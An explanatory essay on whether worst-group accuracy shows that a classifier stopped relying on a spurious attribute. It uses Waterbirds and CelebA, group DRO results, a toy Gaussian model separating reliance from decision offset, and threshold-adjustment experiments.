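# Worst-group accuracy as evidence that a spurious correlation was removed

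## The metrics, the datasets and the claim they are used to support

A spurious correlation is a pattern in a classifier's training data that links the label to something other than what the label means. The usual example is a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most waterbirds in its training photographs appear in front of water, and most landbirds among trees, so the model can classify nearly all of them correctly from the background alone. It then labels a duck in a forest as a landbird and a sparrow over a lake as a waterbird. Because such photographs are rare, these errors barely lower the model's overall accuracy, and a reader who sees only that figure has no reason to suspect a problem.

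The background in this example is the spurious attribute, a property of the input that accompanies the label in the training data but does not define it. The bird, which does define the label, is the core feature. A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Ducks on lakes and sparrows in forests are called bias-aligned because the background points to the correct label, while ducks in forests and sparrows over lakes are bias-conflicting.

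Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or unsure answers. This objective does not distinguish the bird from the background, so ERM tends to produce a model that uses the background when it is easier to learn. The model's reliance on the background is how much its score or decision changes when someone changes only the background. A correction is any change to the data, training, weights or outputs meant to reduce this reliance.

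A correction should thus lower reliance, but the usual evidence that it worked is a set of accuracies. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives worst-group accuracy as the most common measure of a model's robustness to spurious correlations.

### Four summaries of the same accuracies

Write *y* for the label, *a* for the spurious attribute and *g* = (*y*, *a*) for a group. If a test set holds *n* examples, of which *n_g* belong to group *g*, then the accuracy of a model *f* on that group is the share of its examples that *f* labels correctly:

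$$\mathrm{Acc}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{(x,y)\in g}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is the lowest of these numbers. Average-group accuracy, which some papers call unbiased accuracy, is their plain mean over the *m* groups. Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that the model labels correctly, so each group counts in proportion to its size in the test set:

$$\mathrm{WGA}=\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{avg-group}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_g \mathrm{Acc}_g \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{avg}}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g$$

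Waterbirds, the benchmark built around the bird example, needs one more number. Its test set contains far more bias-conflicting photographs than its training set, in proportion, so average accuracy on the test set does not estimate how the model would do on new data that resemble the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore report an adjusted average, which weights each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set. With *N_g* training examples in group *g* and *N* in all:

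$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{adj}}=\sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g$$

An invented table shows how far these summaries can drift apart.

| Group | Training images | Test images | Correct on test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 400 | 396 | 99% |
| Landbird on water | 50 | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 200 | 100 | 95 | 95% |

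The WGA is 60%. Average-group accuracy is (99 + 80 + 60 + 95) / 4 = 83.5%. The model labels 871 of the 1,000 test images correctly, so average accuracy is 87.1%. The adjusted average is 0.70 × 99 + 0.05 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 + 0.20 × 95 = 95.3%. (Some studies report the mean over the bias-conflicting groups alone, which here is 70%.)

Suppose a correction moves the four accuracies to 95, 90, 84 and 92%. WGA rises by 24 points and average accuracy rises from 87.1 to 91.6%, but the adjusted average falls from 95.3 to 93.6%. The common remark that a correction lowers average accuracy somewhat therefore means little unless the reader knows which average is meant, and papers differ in which one they report. The adjusted average makes sense when training and test data contain the same groups in different proportions, but *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026)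 reports plain accuracy because the groups in its experiments differ between training and test.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting and pasting. They took bird photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, which comes with a pixel-level outline of each bird, cropped the birds out, and set them on scenes from a second dataset, Places. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set 95% of the birds of each kind stand on the matching background:

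| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The training set has 4,795 images, of which 56 (1.2%) show waterbirds on land. A rule that predicts the label from the background alone would classify 4,555 images correctly, or 95.0%.

The same rule would do much worse on the test set, because Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds there. Average accuracy would be 50% and WGA zero, but the adjusted average would still be 95%. They split the test set evenly because, with the training proportions, it would hold too few bias-conflicting images for a usable estimate. They also split the validation set evenly. They use these held-out images to choose settings such as when to stop training, and they warn that a skewed validation set would make those choices harder and noisier.

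Waterbirds is known to mislabel three landbird species, the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark, as waterbirds. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) corrected these labels and ran group DRO, the method described below, on the corrected data. It reached a WGA of 94.1%, against 90.6% on the original data. Relabelling three species therefore raised WGA by 3.5 points, a gain that would count as a good result in a methods paper.

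CelebA, the other standard image benchmark, contains celebrity portraits with annotated attributes. The label is hair colour and the spurious attribute is gender. Anyone not annotated as blond counts as "dark-haired".

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |

The CelebA training set has 162,770 images, and 0.9% of them show blond men. Researchers can't create more photos of blond men by pasting images together, as they can with ducks and forest backgrounds, so the test set keeps its natural proportions and includes only 180 blond men.

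The correlation in CelebA also differs from the one in Waterbirds, where each background makes one label far more likely than the other. In CelebA, 94% of the blond people are women, but only 24% of the women are blond, so "dark-haired" is the better guess for either gender. Guessing "blond" for every woman and "dark-haired" for every man would be right on 55% of the training images, while guessing "dark-haired" for everybody would be right on 85%. A model could therefore score poorly on blond men because blond hair is rare, whether or not it uses gender.

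Worst-group accuracy is also often reported on two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences that a model must label as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Its spurious attribute is a negation word such as "never", which occurs unusually often in the contradictions. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or not, and its spurious attribute is the mention of any of eight identities, such as "Muslim" or "female". Combining each identity with each label gives 16 overlapping groups.

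### Group DRO

WGA owes its standing as the field's yardstick largely to the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2020. Its method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), trains on the loss of whichever group is currently worst. ERM can drive the average loss on Waterbirds very low while failing on the 56 waterbirds on land, since they barely register in the average. Group DRO puts a maximum over groups in place of the average over examples:

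$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{(x,y)\in g}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Here *θ* denotes the network's parameters and *ℓ* the loss on one example. Suppose the test data may be any mixture of the known groups, and the goal is the model with the smallest loss on the worst mixture. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is largest when all the weight is on the group with the largest loss. It is therefore enough to minimise the largest group loss, which gives the objective.

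In training, the algorithm keeps a weight *q_g* for every group, and the weights sum to one. It then repeats three operations:

1. Draw a group at random, draw an example from it, and compute the loss on that example.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(*η* × loss), where *η* is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they again sum to one.
3. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, scaled by the group's weight.

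Group DRO gradually gives more weight to a group whose loss stays high, so updates to the network's parameters then mostly benefit that group. An earlier algorithm selected only the worst group at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Group DRO needs group labels, which annotate the spurious attribute, for every training example but not at test time.

At first, with standard settings, group DRO did no better than ERM on the CelebA test set, where both got only 41.1% of the worst group right. In training, ERM got at least 99.9% of the worst group right on all three datasets. Large networks can fit their training data perfectly, rare groups included, which leaves group DRO with no poorly classified group to improve. The remedy was to prevent this perfect fit, which Sagawa and colleagues did in two ways. One was to raise the penalty on large weights to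 between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual strength. The other was early stopping, which on the image datasets meant a single pass through the data. The table gives test WGA in per cent, first for ERM and then for group DRO.

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no benefit |
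| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |
| Best settings for each method | 63.7 / 91.4 | 47.8 / 88.9 | 66.4 / 77.7 |

The comparison in the two middle rows favors group DRO. A restricted network cannot fit every training example, and errors on the rare group add the least to the average loss that ERM minimizes, so the restriction that improves group DRO's worst-group accuracy lowers ERM's. The last row is the fair comparison because it uses the best settings for each method. The often-quoted gains of 10 to 40 points come from that row, where group DRO's average accuracy (adjusted average accuracy for Waterbirds) was one to four points lower than ERM's.

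When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, without the worst-group objective, WGA reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, which is most of the gain of group DRO over ERM. On MultiNLI, equal sampling gave 64.8%, slightly below ERM.

These results are seven years old, and group DRO is now mainly a baseline for newer methods to match. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a WGA for group DRO of 90.6% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 69.0% on CivilComments, compared with 62.6%, 47.7% and 58.6% for ERM. The paper's own method, which weights training examples by their similarity to a small reference set with group labels, scores 90.9%, 90.4% and 71.0% without group labels for the training data. The group DRO figures are close to those from 2019, but this is weak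 evidence that the results replicate, because Jo and colleagues took baseline scores from earlier papers wherever they could.

Group DRO does much worse in a second recent comparison, *Rank2Replace* (2026), reaching only 54.0% on Waterbirds and 56.3% on CelebA. The experimental conditions almost certainly differ, since plain training also does much worse there on Waterbirds, at 37.1%. On CelebA, however, plain training scores 51.7%, a little better than in the October comparison, and group DRO adds about 5 points instead of about 42. A method's gain in WGA evidently depends on the training conditions as well as the method.

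### What a higher score is taken to show

Researchers who report a higher worst-group accuracy usually draw one of three conclusions from it, and they do not always distinguish between them. The weakest is that the model now performs better on its worst group. A stronger one is that the model relies less on the spurious attribute, and the strongest is that it no longer uses the attribute at all.

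The modest conclusion nearly restates the number. Jo and colleagues point out that WGA is a lower bound on accuracy for any mixture of the same groups. The model in the invented table is right at least 60% of the time however the proportions of birds and backgrounds change, because no weighted average of 99, 80, 60 and 95 can fall below 60. Someone who doesn't know which groups a model will be used on has good reason to want a high lower bound, whatever the model does internally.

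The floor depends on each group keeping the same kind of members. Jo, Kim and Chae tested this on CelebA by including only blond men without glasses in the training set's blond male group and only blond men with glasses in the test set's. Group DRO's WGA was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the ordinary split. Both experiments used the same labels, spurious attribute and group definitions.

Claims about reliance go further and are common in the literature. Jo, Kim and Chae themselves write that group DRO "effectively minimizes the model's reliance on spurious correlations". Sagawa and colleagues concluded from their experiments that group DRO "can prevent models from learning pre-specified spurious correlations", which is nearly the strongest of the three conclusions. Their evidence was the accuracies in the table above. They did not test whether changing the background behind a given bird changed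 the model's answer.

Ye and colleagues state that if a model does not exploit spurious attributes, its WGA will be high. That is plausible for a model that has learned the core feature well, though a model that ignored the background and could not recognise ducks would still score badly. Inferring low reliance from a high WGA requires the converse, that a model with a high WGA does not exploit spurious attributes, and this does not follow. Accuracy on landbirds over water and accuracy on landbirds over land are also measured on separate sets of images, whereas reliance concerns what the model would have predicted for a single image if its background had been different.

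Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, make a related complaint about the field. Because researchers judge corrections mainly by final performance, they argue, it remains unclear whether a correction has removed a cue's influence or only altered the last step, where the network turns its internal state into an answer. Their own measure starts from a pair of images, one with the cue and one without. For Waterbirds they keep the bird fixed and remove or replace the background. If *z_c* is the score that the model gives to its original answer *c*, the influence of the cue *q* on image *x* is

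$$\Delta_q(x)=z_c(x)-z_c(x\setminus q)$$

where *x* \ *q* is the image without the cue. A positive value means that the cue was raising the score. The answer itself need not change. Suppose that a duck on a lake scores 5 for "waterbird" and 1 for "landbird", and that without the lake the first score drops to 3 while the second stays put. The model says "waterbird" both times, so the image counts as correct with or without the lake, although the lake accounted for half of the original margin.

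A rise in worst-group accuracy (WGA) clearly benefits the worst group, at least when the groups' members stay the same. The remaining evidence is needed to determine whether it also shows that a model relies less on the spurious attribute or has stopped using it.

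## What group accuracies can reveal about reliance in theory

According to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), relying on a spurious feature typically leads to poor worst-group accuracy. One way to check how far this holds is to calculate the accuracies of a toy classifier whose reliance on the spurious feature is a single known number.

### A classifier with known reliance

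Let the label *y* and the attribute *a* each be +1 or −1. In the bird example, *y* = +1 means waterbird and *a* = +1 means water background. The classifier computes

$$\text{score} = m\,y + r\,a + b + \varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

and answers "waterbird" when the score is positive. Here *m* is the core signal, the distance by which the bird itself moves the score towards the right answer. Reliance is *r*, so replacing land with water raises the score by 2*r*. The offset *b* shifts every score equally, which has the same effect as moving the decision threshold. The noise *ε* covers everything else that varies between photographs, and its standard deviation is the unit for the other three numbers.

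The classifier is right about a waterbird when the score is above zero and right about a landbird when it is below. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{(y,a)}=\Phi(m+r\,y\,a+b\,y)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The product *ya* is +1 in the bias-aligned groups and −1 in the bias-conflicting ones. Across the four groups every combination of signs occurs, so in one group the reliance and the offset both count against the right answer. That group is the worst:

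$$\mathrm{WGA}=\Phi(m-|r|-|b|)$$

Reliance and offset enter this formula in the same way, so they cannot be separated using WGA. Suppose *m* = 2, *r* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, as might happen if waterbirds were rare in training. The table gives the percentage accuracies of this classifier and of three altered versions with the same core signal.

| Classifier | *r* | *b* | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | WGA |
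|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | −1 | 93.3 | 69.1 | 99.98 | 99.4 | 69.1 |
| Offset removed | 0.5 | 0 | 99.4 | 93.3 | 99.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Reliance removed | 0 | −1 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 84.1 |
| Reliance doubled, offset removed | 1 | 0 | 99.9 | 84.1 | 99.9 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

The offset can be removed from a trained network without changing its features. Removing it raises WGA by 24 points and does not change *r*. Removing the reliance but keeping the offset raises WGA by only 15 points, so a classifier that uses the background scores 9 points higher than one that ignores it. In the last row, reliance has doubled, but WGA is still 15 points above its starting value.

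Theoretical work on spurious correlations sometimes drops the offset early. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, begin with a formula for group error that includes a free threshold. They then assume that the training data consist almost entirely of the two bias-aligned groups, in equal numbers, and place the threshold halfway between them. In the notation used here, their worst-group error becomes Φ(*r* − *m*) for positive *r*. They correctly use this result to justify a training penalty on reliance, since lowering *r* with *m* held fixed must raise WGA. But even without an offset, a higher WGA does not show that *r* fell, because a larger *m* also raises WGA.

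### The gap within one class

The offset affects both groups of the same class equally, so it drops out when one compares them. Applying the inverse of Φ to the two accuracies gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{aligned}})-\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{conflicting}})=(m+r+by)-(m-r+by)=2r$$

For the original classifier, the waterbird accuracies of 93.3% and 69.1% correspond to 1.5 and 0.5, and the landbird accuracies to 3.5 and 2.5. The gap is 1 in both classes, so *r* = 0.5. Removing the offset changes the values to 2.5 and 1.5 in both classes, but the gap is still 1.

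When the offset goes to zero, the raw accuracy difference between the two waterbird groups shrinks from 24.2 to 6.1 percentage points, while the difference between the two landbird groups grows from 0.6 to 6.1. These differences could mislead a reader into concluding that the classifier now relies less on the background for waterbirds and more for landbirds, although *r* did not change.

The same calculation works on any table of group accuracies. In the invented example of the previous section, the correction changed accuracy on waterbirds from 95% and 60% to 92% and 84%, and on landbirds from 99% and 80% to 95% and 90%. The transformed gap falls from 1.39 to 0.41 for waterbirds and from 1.48 to 0.36 for landbirds. If the toy model fits, the correction cut reliance by roughly three quarters. This can't be calculated from WGA and an average alone.

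The gap has two limitations even when the model is right. Φ⁻¹ is infinite at an accuracy of 100%, so the gap is useless for groups without test errors. The gap also measures reliance relative to the noise, so a correction that halved the noise without changing the background's effect on the score would double the gap.

### Reliance of the score and reliance of the decision

Now keep the bird and the noise fixed and swap the background. The score always moves by 2*r*, but the answer changes only if the rest of the score, *my* + *b* + *ε*, lies between −*r* and *r*. For positive *r*, the share of class *y* whose answer flips is

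$$\mathrm{Flip}_y=\Phi(m+by+r)-\Phi(m+by-r)$$

The original classifier flips on 24.2% of waterbirds and 0.6% of landbirds, or 12.4% of an even mixture. With the offset removed, it flips on 6.1% of each class. Removing the offset halves the overall flip rate without changing *r*, because fewer waterbirds now have scores near zero.

An extreme offset also lowers the flip rate. At *b* = −4, the classifier labels nearly everything a landbird. Its prediction flips for only 3.0% of an even mixture, but its WGA is 0.6%.

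The score's reliance, *r*, must therefore be distinguished from the decision's reliance, the flip rate. Someone who will only use the model on photographs like those in the test set may care only about decisions. The score's reliance matters once the core signal weakens. A classifier with *m* = 5, *r* = 3 and no offset has a WGA of 97.7% and flips on 2.3% of images, fewer than the classifier with a sixth of its reliance. If fog or foliage then hides part of each bird and *m* drops to 2, accuracy on the bias-conflicting groups falls to 15.9%.

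In this toy model, the flip rate of a class equals the raw difference between its two group accuracies only because water always pushes the score in the same direction. If the classifier instead recognised 10% of waterbirds only on water and another 10% only on land, the two accuracies would be equal, but 20% of the answers would flip.

Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, proved a general version of this. Statistical independence between a yes-or-no prediction and the attribute places no bound on how often changing the attribute would change the prediction. In their simplest case, a variable is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the attribute's value. The observed frequencies are the same whether changing the attribute never affects the variable or always reverses it.

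High accuracy does impose a bound, however. A flip between two answers means that one of them is wrong. If the two groups of a class contain interchangeable birds, the flip rate therefore lies between the difference of their accuracies and the sum of their error rates:

$$|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{aligned}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{conflicting}}|\ \le\ \mathrm{Flip}\ \le\ (1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{aligned}})+(1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{conflicting}})$$

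The flip rate is therefore at most 2(1 − WGA). A WGA of 95% allows at most 10% of answers to flip, while a WGA of 70% allows up to 60%. A very high WGA is thus evidence about decisions, provided the groups are interchangeable, but it does not limit how much the score relies on the spurious feature.

### Groups that differ in more than the attribute

Groups in the same class often differ in core signal as well as background. Suppose that waterbirds on land tend to be smaller in the frame, so that *m* is 1 for them and 2 for waterbirds on water. A classifier with *r* = 0 and no offset then gets 84.1% of waterbirds on land and 97.7% of waterbirds on water right, and the within-class gap is 1, as if *r* were 0.5. A difference in core signal can also hide reliance on the background. If *r* is 0.5 and the core signal is 1.5 in the aligned group and 2.5 in the conflicting group, both accuracies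 are 97.7% and the gap is zero. In general, the gap equals 2*r* plus the aligned group's core signal minus the conflicting group's.

*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2019) showed that adding the same amount of noise to everyone's features can produce unequal losses between groups, even with infinite data. On three real datasets, noise widened the discrepancy when the groups had different distributions but not when the distributions were similar.

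Researchers in algorithmic fairness call a closely related problem infra-marginality. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) illustrates it with defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested about 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The paper's risk scores separate future offenders from others about equally well in both groups, but a single threshold gives black defendants a much higher false positive rate because more of them have estimated risks above it. Degrading the scores for black defendants until they are barely better than random can equalise the two rates, so more equal error rates can result from poorer predictions.

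*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) constructs two scenarios in which the label, attribute and score have the same joint distribution. The first is the toy model above with *m* = 1, *r* = 1 and *b* = 0, in which the score adds the attribute to a noisy measurement of the label. In the second, the score is a single feature, such as a loan applicant's income, which correlates with the attribute and by itself determines the chance of repayment. This score makes no separate use of the attribute. In both scenarios, accuracy is 97.7% on the aligned groups and 50% on the conflicting ones. No statistic computed from the label, attribute and score, including the within-class gap, can distinguish the two.

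Knowing how the data arose can help in interpreting group accuracies. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider predictors whose output would not change if someone intervened on the attribute alone. When the label and the attribute both shape the input, as when someone combines a chosen bird with a chosen background, such a predictor must have the same distribution of outputs for every attribute value within each class. A genuine accuracy gap within a class then proves that the attribute affects the predictions. The condition can be different when the input causes the label, as when the text of a product review influences how many readers vote it helpful. If the attribute and the label also share a common cause, an invariant predictor must have the same overall distribution of outputs for every attribute value, but its accuracies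 within a class may well differ between those values. Veitch and colleagues stress that these conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

Waterbirds is close to the first case by construction, so its within-class gap should be fairly informative. The same inference is harder to defend for CelebA, because photographs of blond men may differ from those of blond women in lighting, hair length or the accuracy of the hair label.

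### Removing a feature can lower accuracy

If a model stops using a spurious feature, one might at least expect its error to fall on data where the correlation no longer holds. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) proves this under one condition. On the deployment data, the spurious feature must tell nothing about the target *y* beyond what the core features tell. Let *h* be the predictor and *h̄* the same predictor averaged over the spurious feature, with the core features held fixed. Then

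$$\mathbb E[(h-y)^2]=\mathbb E[(\bar h-y)^2]+\mathbb E[(h-\bar h)^2]$$

The last term is the variation that the spurious feature causes, so averaging it out always reduces squared error. But researchers usually remove a feature by retraining without it, which produces a different predictor from *h̄* and isn't guaranteed to reduce squared error.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, analysed how removing a spurious feature affects linear regression without noise. The core features *z* determine both the target, *y* = *θ*·*z*, and the spurious feature, *s* = *β*·*z*, so dropping *s* loses no information. The model is overparameterised, with more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared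 weights.

Their smallest example has two core features, *z*₁ and *z*₂, a target *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, and a spurious feature *s* = *z*₁ + *αz*₂. The only training example is *z* = (1, 0), with *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Without *s*, the smallest weights that fit are 2 on *z*₁ and 0 on *z*₂. With *s*, they are 1 on *z*₁, 0 on *z*₂ and 1 on *s*, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Since *s* includes *αz*₂, this second model implicitly gives *z*₂ a weight of *α*, while the true weight is 2. If *α* = 2, the model with the spurious feature is right everywhere, and removing the feature creates an error. If *α* = −2, removing it halves the error on *z*₂.

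The general result has the same logic. Let *w* be the weight that training gives to *s*, and let *A* describe how much a test group varies in the directions that were absent from the training data. The model with *s* has the lower error on that group exactly when

$$w^2\,\beta^\top A\,\beta\;<\;2w\,\beta^\top A\,\theta$$

In words, *s* must relate to the target with the same sign in the unseen directions as in the seen ones, and its weight must not be too large. *A* differs between groups, so removing one feature can help one group and hurt another. Khani and Liang also prove that balancing the data does not determine whether removing *s* helps. Unless *s* is proportional to *y*, they can keep all the values of *s* and *y* fixed and choose the core features so that either model, with or without *s*, has the lower error.

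Their second measure of error evaluates each example at the value of *s* that makes the error largest. In their setting, the model with *s* always has a higher error by this measure than the model without it. The model with *s* can therefore be more accurate and also rely more on *s*.

Khani and Liang found uneven effects in trained classifiers too. On 1,000 labelled CelebA portraits, they predicted whether a celebrity wore lipstick, with and without an input indicating whether the person wore earrings. Withholding the input raised accuracy from 33.3 to 59.1% on people wearing earrings but no lipstick, the worst group, and lowered it from 95.0 to 84.1% on people wearing both. The photographs still showed the earrings, so this removed a shortcut to the attribute more than the attribute itself. When they deleted identity terms from online comments, accuracy rose by 19 points on non-toxic comments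 containing "gay" and fell by 40 points on toxic ones. Some of that fall reflects biased labels, because annotators had marked comments like "username is gay" as toxic.

Removing a spurious correlation may also shift the model's reliance to something else. In a small example with two spurious features, deleting one raises the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1. Worst-group accuracy could improve while this happens if the deleted feature is the only spurious feature used to define the groups.

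### Comparison with a clean classifier

If a low accuracy may come from hard images, a natural remedy is to ask how well a model that ignores the attribute would do on the same images. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, turned this idea into a "spuriousness score". They pool the bias-conflicting examples into a minority set and compare the accuracy of the model *f* on it with that of a clean classifier:

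$$\psi(f)=\left|1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}^{f}(S_{\min})}{\mathrm{Acc}^{\text{clean}}(S_{\min})}\right|$$

A score of zero means that *f* does as well as the clean reference. Kumar and colleagues tested the score on artificial sentences in which the task was to detect number words and the spurious attribute was sentence length. They could change the length directly and record how far the predicted probability moved. The score had a correlation of 0.83 with this movement, which is good support for the score, though from a single artificial dataset.

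The comparison corrects for difficult images but not for the offset. Suppose the reference is a toy classifier with *m* = 2 and neither reliance nor offset, which is right 97.7% of the time in every group. The classifier with *r* = 0.5 and no offset gets 93.3% of the conflicting examples right, so its spuriousness score is 0.045. The classifier with no reliance and *b* = −1 averages 92.0% over the two conflicting groups and gets a higher spuriousness score, 0.059, even though it ignores the background.

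A clean reference is also difficult to obtain, because ordinary training on the full data will not reliably produce one, even when the core features alone could classify every example correctly. Kumar and colleagues prove this for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. If the spurious feature agrees with the label on those nearest examples, giving it some weight widens the margin, so the trained classifier uses it.

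Their solution is to train the reference on examples that all share one value of the attribute, which removes the correlation. For Waterbirds, this could mean using only photographs with land backgrounds, 3,498 of landbirds and 56 of waterbirds. With so few waterbirds, the reference would probably have a weaker core signal and a large offset of its own. Also, if *a* is always −1 in training, the toy score becomes *my* + (*b* − *r*) + *ε*, and the data can determine only the difference *b* − *r*. A classifier with *r* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5 fits these photographs exactly as well as one with both at zero, and its reliance would be visible only on water backgrounds, which were absent from training. Confirming that the reference does not rely on the background would require changing the background and measuring the effect on the score, and a researcher able to do that could test the original model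 directly.

### Why large models fail on small groups

The toy classifier takes *r* as given. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues asked why training produces a large *r* in big networks, even when it gives small groups extra weight (*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, 2020). They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA. The narrowest had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while those large enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%. Average error fell over the same range.

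Their explanation is that large models can memorise individual examples but tend towards solutions that require little memorisation. A model that uses the background classifies the majority correctly and has to memorise only the exceptions, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, whereas a model that uses the bird has to memorise every example whose bird is hard to recognise, and these occur in all groups. Using the background therefore requires less memorisation if the majority is large and the background is the clearer signal.

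Sagawa and colleagues made this precise for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features that it can use to memorise training examples. Among all classifiers that fit the training data, training selects the one with the smallest weights. The squared size of the weights grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier relies on the spurious feature, and with the size of the whole training set if it relies on the core feature. They prove that the worst-group error is at least 2/3 with high probability when the majority share is at least 2000/2001, the spurious feature is clear and there are enough noise features. Without the noise features, a reweighted classifier can keep the worst-group error below 1/4.

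The analysis also explains why giving small groups extra weight fails in large models. Once a linear classifier can fit every example, reweighting does not change which solution has the smallest weights. Discarding majority examples does change it, because fewer hard examples are left to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on a group-balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA and got a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Average error was about 11% for both.

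*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses a simplified model to show how the difference between groups begins. In this model, the loss on majority examples falls from the start of training, but the loss on minority examples initially rises above that of a fifty-fifty guess if the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the core signal. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), there is still no substantial theoretical justification for how real networks nevertheless learn core features alongside spurious ones.

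In the 2020 study, Sagawa and colleagues had unusually good grounds for attributing worst-group errors to reliance on the spurious features, because the groups in their synthetic data differed only in the label and the attribute. Large models misclassified about 55% of the worst group in that data. When the researchers replaced the spurious features with uninformative noise, increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error, and a large model had the lowest. They could not make the same replacement in CelebA, and they note that groups in real datasets can differ in other ways, such as how many of their labels are wrong.

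## Experiments that change only the decision threshold

In the toy classifier, removing the offset raised worst-group accuracy (WGA) by 24 points without changing how the classifier used the background. Researchers can do nearly the same to a real network in a few seconds. They freeze the trained network and multiply its score for each class by a constant chosen on validation data.

### What one constant does

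Suppose a network trained on CelebA gives a photograph of a blond man a score of 0.3 for "blond" and 0.7 for "dark-haired", and so wrongly classifies him as dark-haired. Multiplying every blond score by 3 and leaving the dark-haired scores unchanged gives him 0.9 for "blond" and 0.7 for "dark-haired", which corrects the error. When two scores sum to one, multiplying one of them by *s* lowers its decision threshold from 0.5 to 1/(1 + *s*), which is 0.25 here. The lower threshold also misclassifies dark-haired people whose blond scores are between 0.25 and 0.5.

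The multiplication does not change how the network uses gender. Suppose the same portrait, altered to show a woman, would have scored 0.6 for "blond". Before the multiplication, the two versions differ by 1.25 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two class scores. Multiplying by the constant adds log 3 to the log-odds of both versions, so they still differ by 1.25.

A larger constant raises accuracy on both blond groups and lowers it on both dark-haired groups. WGA therefore peaks about where accuracy is equal on the worse blond group and the worse dark-haired group.

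One way to set the constant is from the class priors, the share of each label in the training data. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, derive the rule. Let *η_y*(*x*) be the true probability of class *y* for image *x*, *π_y* the share of that class in the data, and *g_y* the weight that the user wants the class to have. For a large family of losses, the best scores are

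$$f_y(x)\;\propto\;\frac{g_y}{\pi_y}\,\eta_y(x)$$

With equal weights, this rule divides each class's score by that class's share of the training set. Blond people make up 14.9% of the CelebA training set, so the blond score grows by a factor of 0.851/0.149 = 5.7 relative to the non-blond score, and the threshold for predicting blond falls to 0.149. The rule does not use gender. With two classes, only one constant is needed, and it is safer to search for it on validation data because a network's scores only estimate the true probabilities.

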